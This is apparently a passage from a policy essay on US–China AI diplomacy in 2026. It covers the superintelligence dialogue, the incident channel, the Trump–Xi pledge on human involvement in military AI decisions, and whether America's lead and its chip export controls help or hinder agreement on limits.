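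An incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the warning would work only if Beijing believed it, and Beijing might have doubts because a government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Officials also can't warn anyone about an incident that a company hasn't reported to them.

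Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

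The superintelligence dialogue and incident channel that the US and China agreed to in September do not limit AI capabilities. Both countries can train any model they like, as fast as they like, and still comply fully. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted to keep it that way, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

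### What the November meeting produced

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful because better tests make any later limit easier to enforce. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development. Two days before the meeting, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

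Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and Xi again called for coordination and human control. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific safety mechanism in its account, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day, Bessent announced a more definite result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This seems to go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

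It is unclear how much further the promise goes. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", so it may not cover smaller strikes. The promise is also nearly impossible to verify. An inspector examining a drone couldn't tell whether its operator would approve each target in wartime, and a software update could quickly remove the approval step. The understanding might still make both armies more careful, but it restricts only how they use AI, not how capable the AI can be.

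### What China says it wants

Beijing presents itself as the government that wants rules for AI. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and Chinese diplomats promote a Global AI Governance Initiative at the United Nations. In September Xi told Trump that the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which is also a request, because China wants American chips.

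The Chinese experts who comment in state media are harsher. The Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, ran two articles in September about Amodei's call for a slowdown. In Qi's article, several experts argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who want to race both aim to contain China. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative" for companies whose investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, at a trade research academy, thought Americans expected other countries to treat the United States the way it would treat them.

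Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, made the complaint more carefully in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, saying that AI governance shouldn't become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold back other countries.

A state newspaper chooses experts who agree with the government, so these articles show Beijing's line better than the range of Chinese opinion. But the complaint about Amodei has a basis, because his proposal looks from Beijing like an offer to slow down at China's expense. Chen cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead, and Amodei's plan combines restraint at home with tighter chip controls.

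The charge doesn't fit everyone on the American side. People who want to prohibit superintelligence would stop American companies too, and Tegmark argued against seeking dominance at all. Beijing's own calls for common rules have also committed it to little so far. As reported, neither of Xi's statements to Trump came with an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

### Does a lead help or hurt?

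Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give the United States the leverage to get China to negotiate. A country that is losing a race has more to gain from stopping it. Critics such as Katzke and Futerman reply that a country seeking dominance can't easily persuade its rival that it wants mutual restraint. Tighter controls and a growing American lead should make China offer more if Anthropic is right, but more hostile and less willing to talk if the critics are.

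In 2026 China kept talking while the United States tightened its controls. On 6 November Vice Premier He Lifeng told Treasury Secretary Bessent of China's "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Ten days later the US government announced its rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect the day Trump and Xi met. Xi still went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

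So new restrictions don't automatically end a dialogue, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim. The year's events are also weak evidence for Anthropic's view. China agreed to nothing that would slow its AI companies, and Washington doesn't appear to have asked it to. Chinese models were only months behind, so nobody has tested what Beijing would do if they were two years behind. The two governments had other reasons to stay friendly, including tariffs, farm exports and a trade truce that expires in January 2027.

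The clearest resistance to limits came from the United States, the country in the lead. The Straits Times reports that at the September summit Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is a problem for Anthropic's argument, because a lead can make the leading country less interested in a limit even as it makes the trailing country more interested. A president who feared losing control of AI might use a long lead to negotiate, but one who mainly wanted to win would have little reason to.

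Supporters of either view can cite the INF Treaty. In 1981 the United States offered to cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviets refused, and when the American missiles arrived in late 1983, their negotiators walked out. They came back in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987. Pressure probably helped, but it first led to the walkout, and it might have achieved little under a different Soviet leader.

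### Keeping or trading the chip controls

The United States also gave up the missiles it had used as leverage, under conditions it had stated from the start. So far it has made no comparable offer on chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy, but didn't name anything China could do to get a better one.

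Washington can probably keep its chip export controls, as it did in 2026, and still get an agreement on incidents or military use. Such an agreement would require little of China, and an accident with AI could hurt China whether or not it can buy Nvidia's chips. An agreement to limit capability would be harder to reach, because China would be accepting a ceiling or a slower pace while the United States kept several times as much compute and went on restricting China's supply. Beijing would probably sign only if it thought the alternative was disaster.

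Lifting the controls in advance would be a poor bargain, though. China could use the new chips to catch up and then lose interest in a limit, and Washington couldn't get the chips back. When Washington relaxed the rules for the H200 in January, it got no limit on Chinese AI in return. A more cautious trade would go in stages. China would open some data centres to inspectors, the United States would license better chips for those sites alone, and each further delivery would depend on China passing the previous inspection. If inspectors found a breach, China would keep only the chips it already had.

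Even this might not tempt Beijing for long. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If that industry catches up, offering access to American chips will give the United States less leverage. American sales records will also reveal less about how much compute China has, so inspectors will have to count chips at Chinese factories, which will require Beijing's permission.
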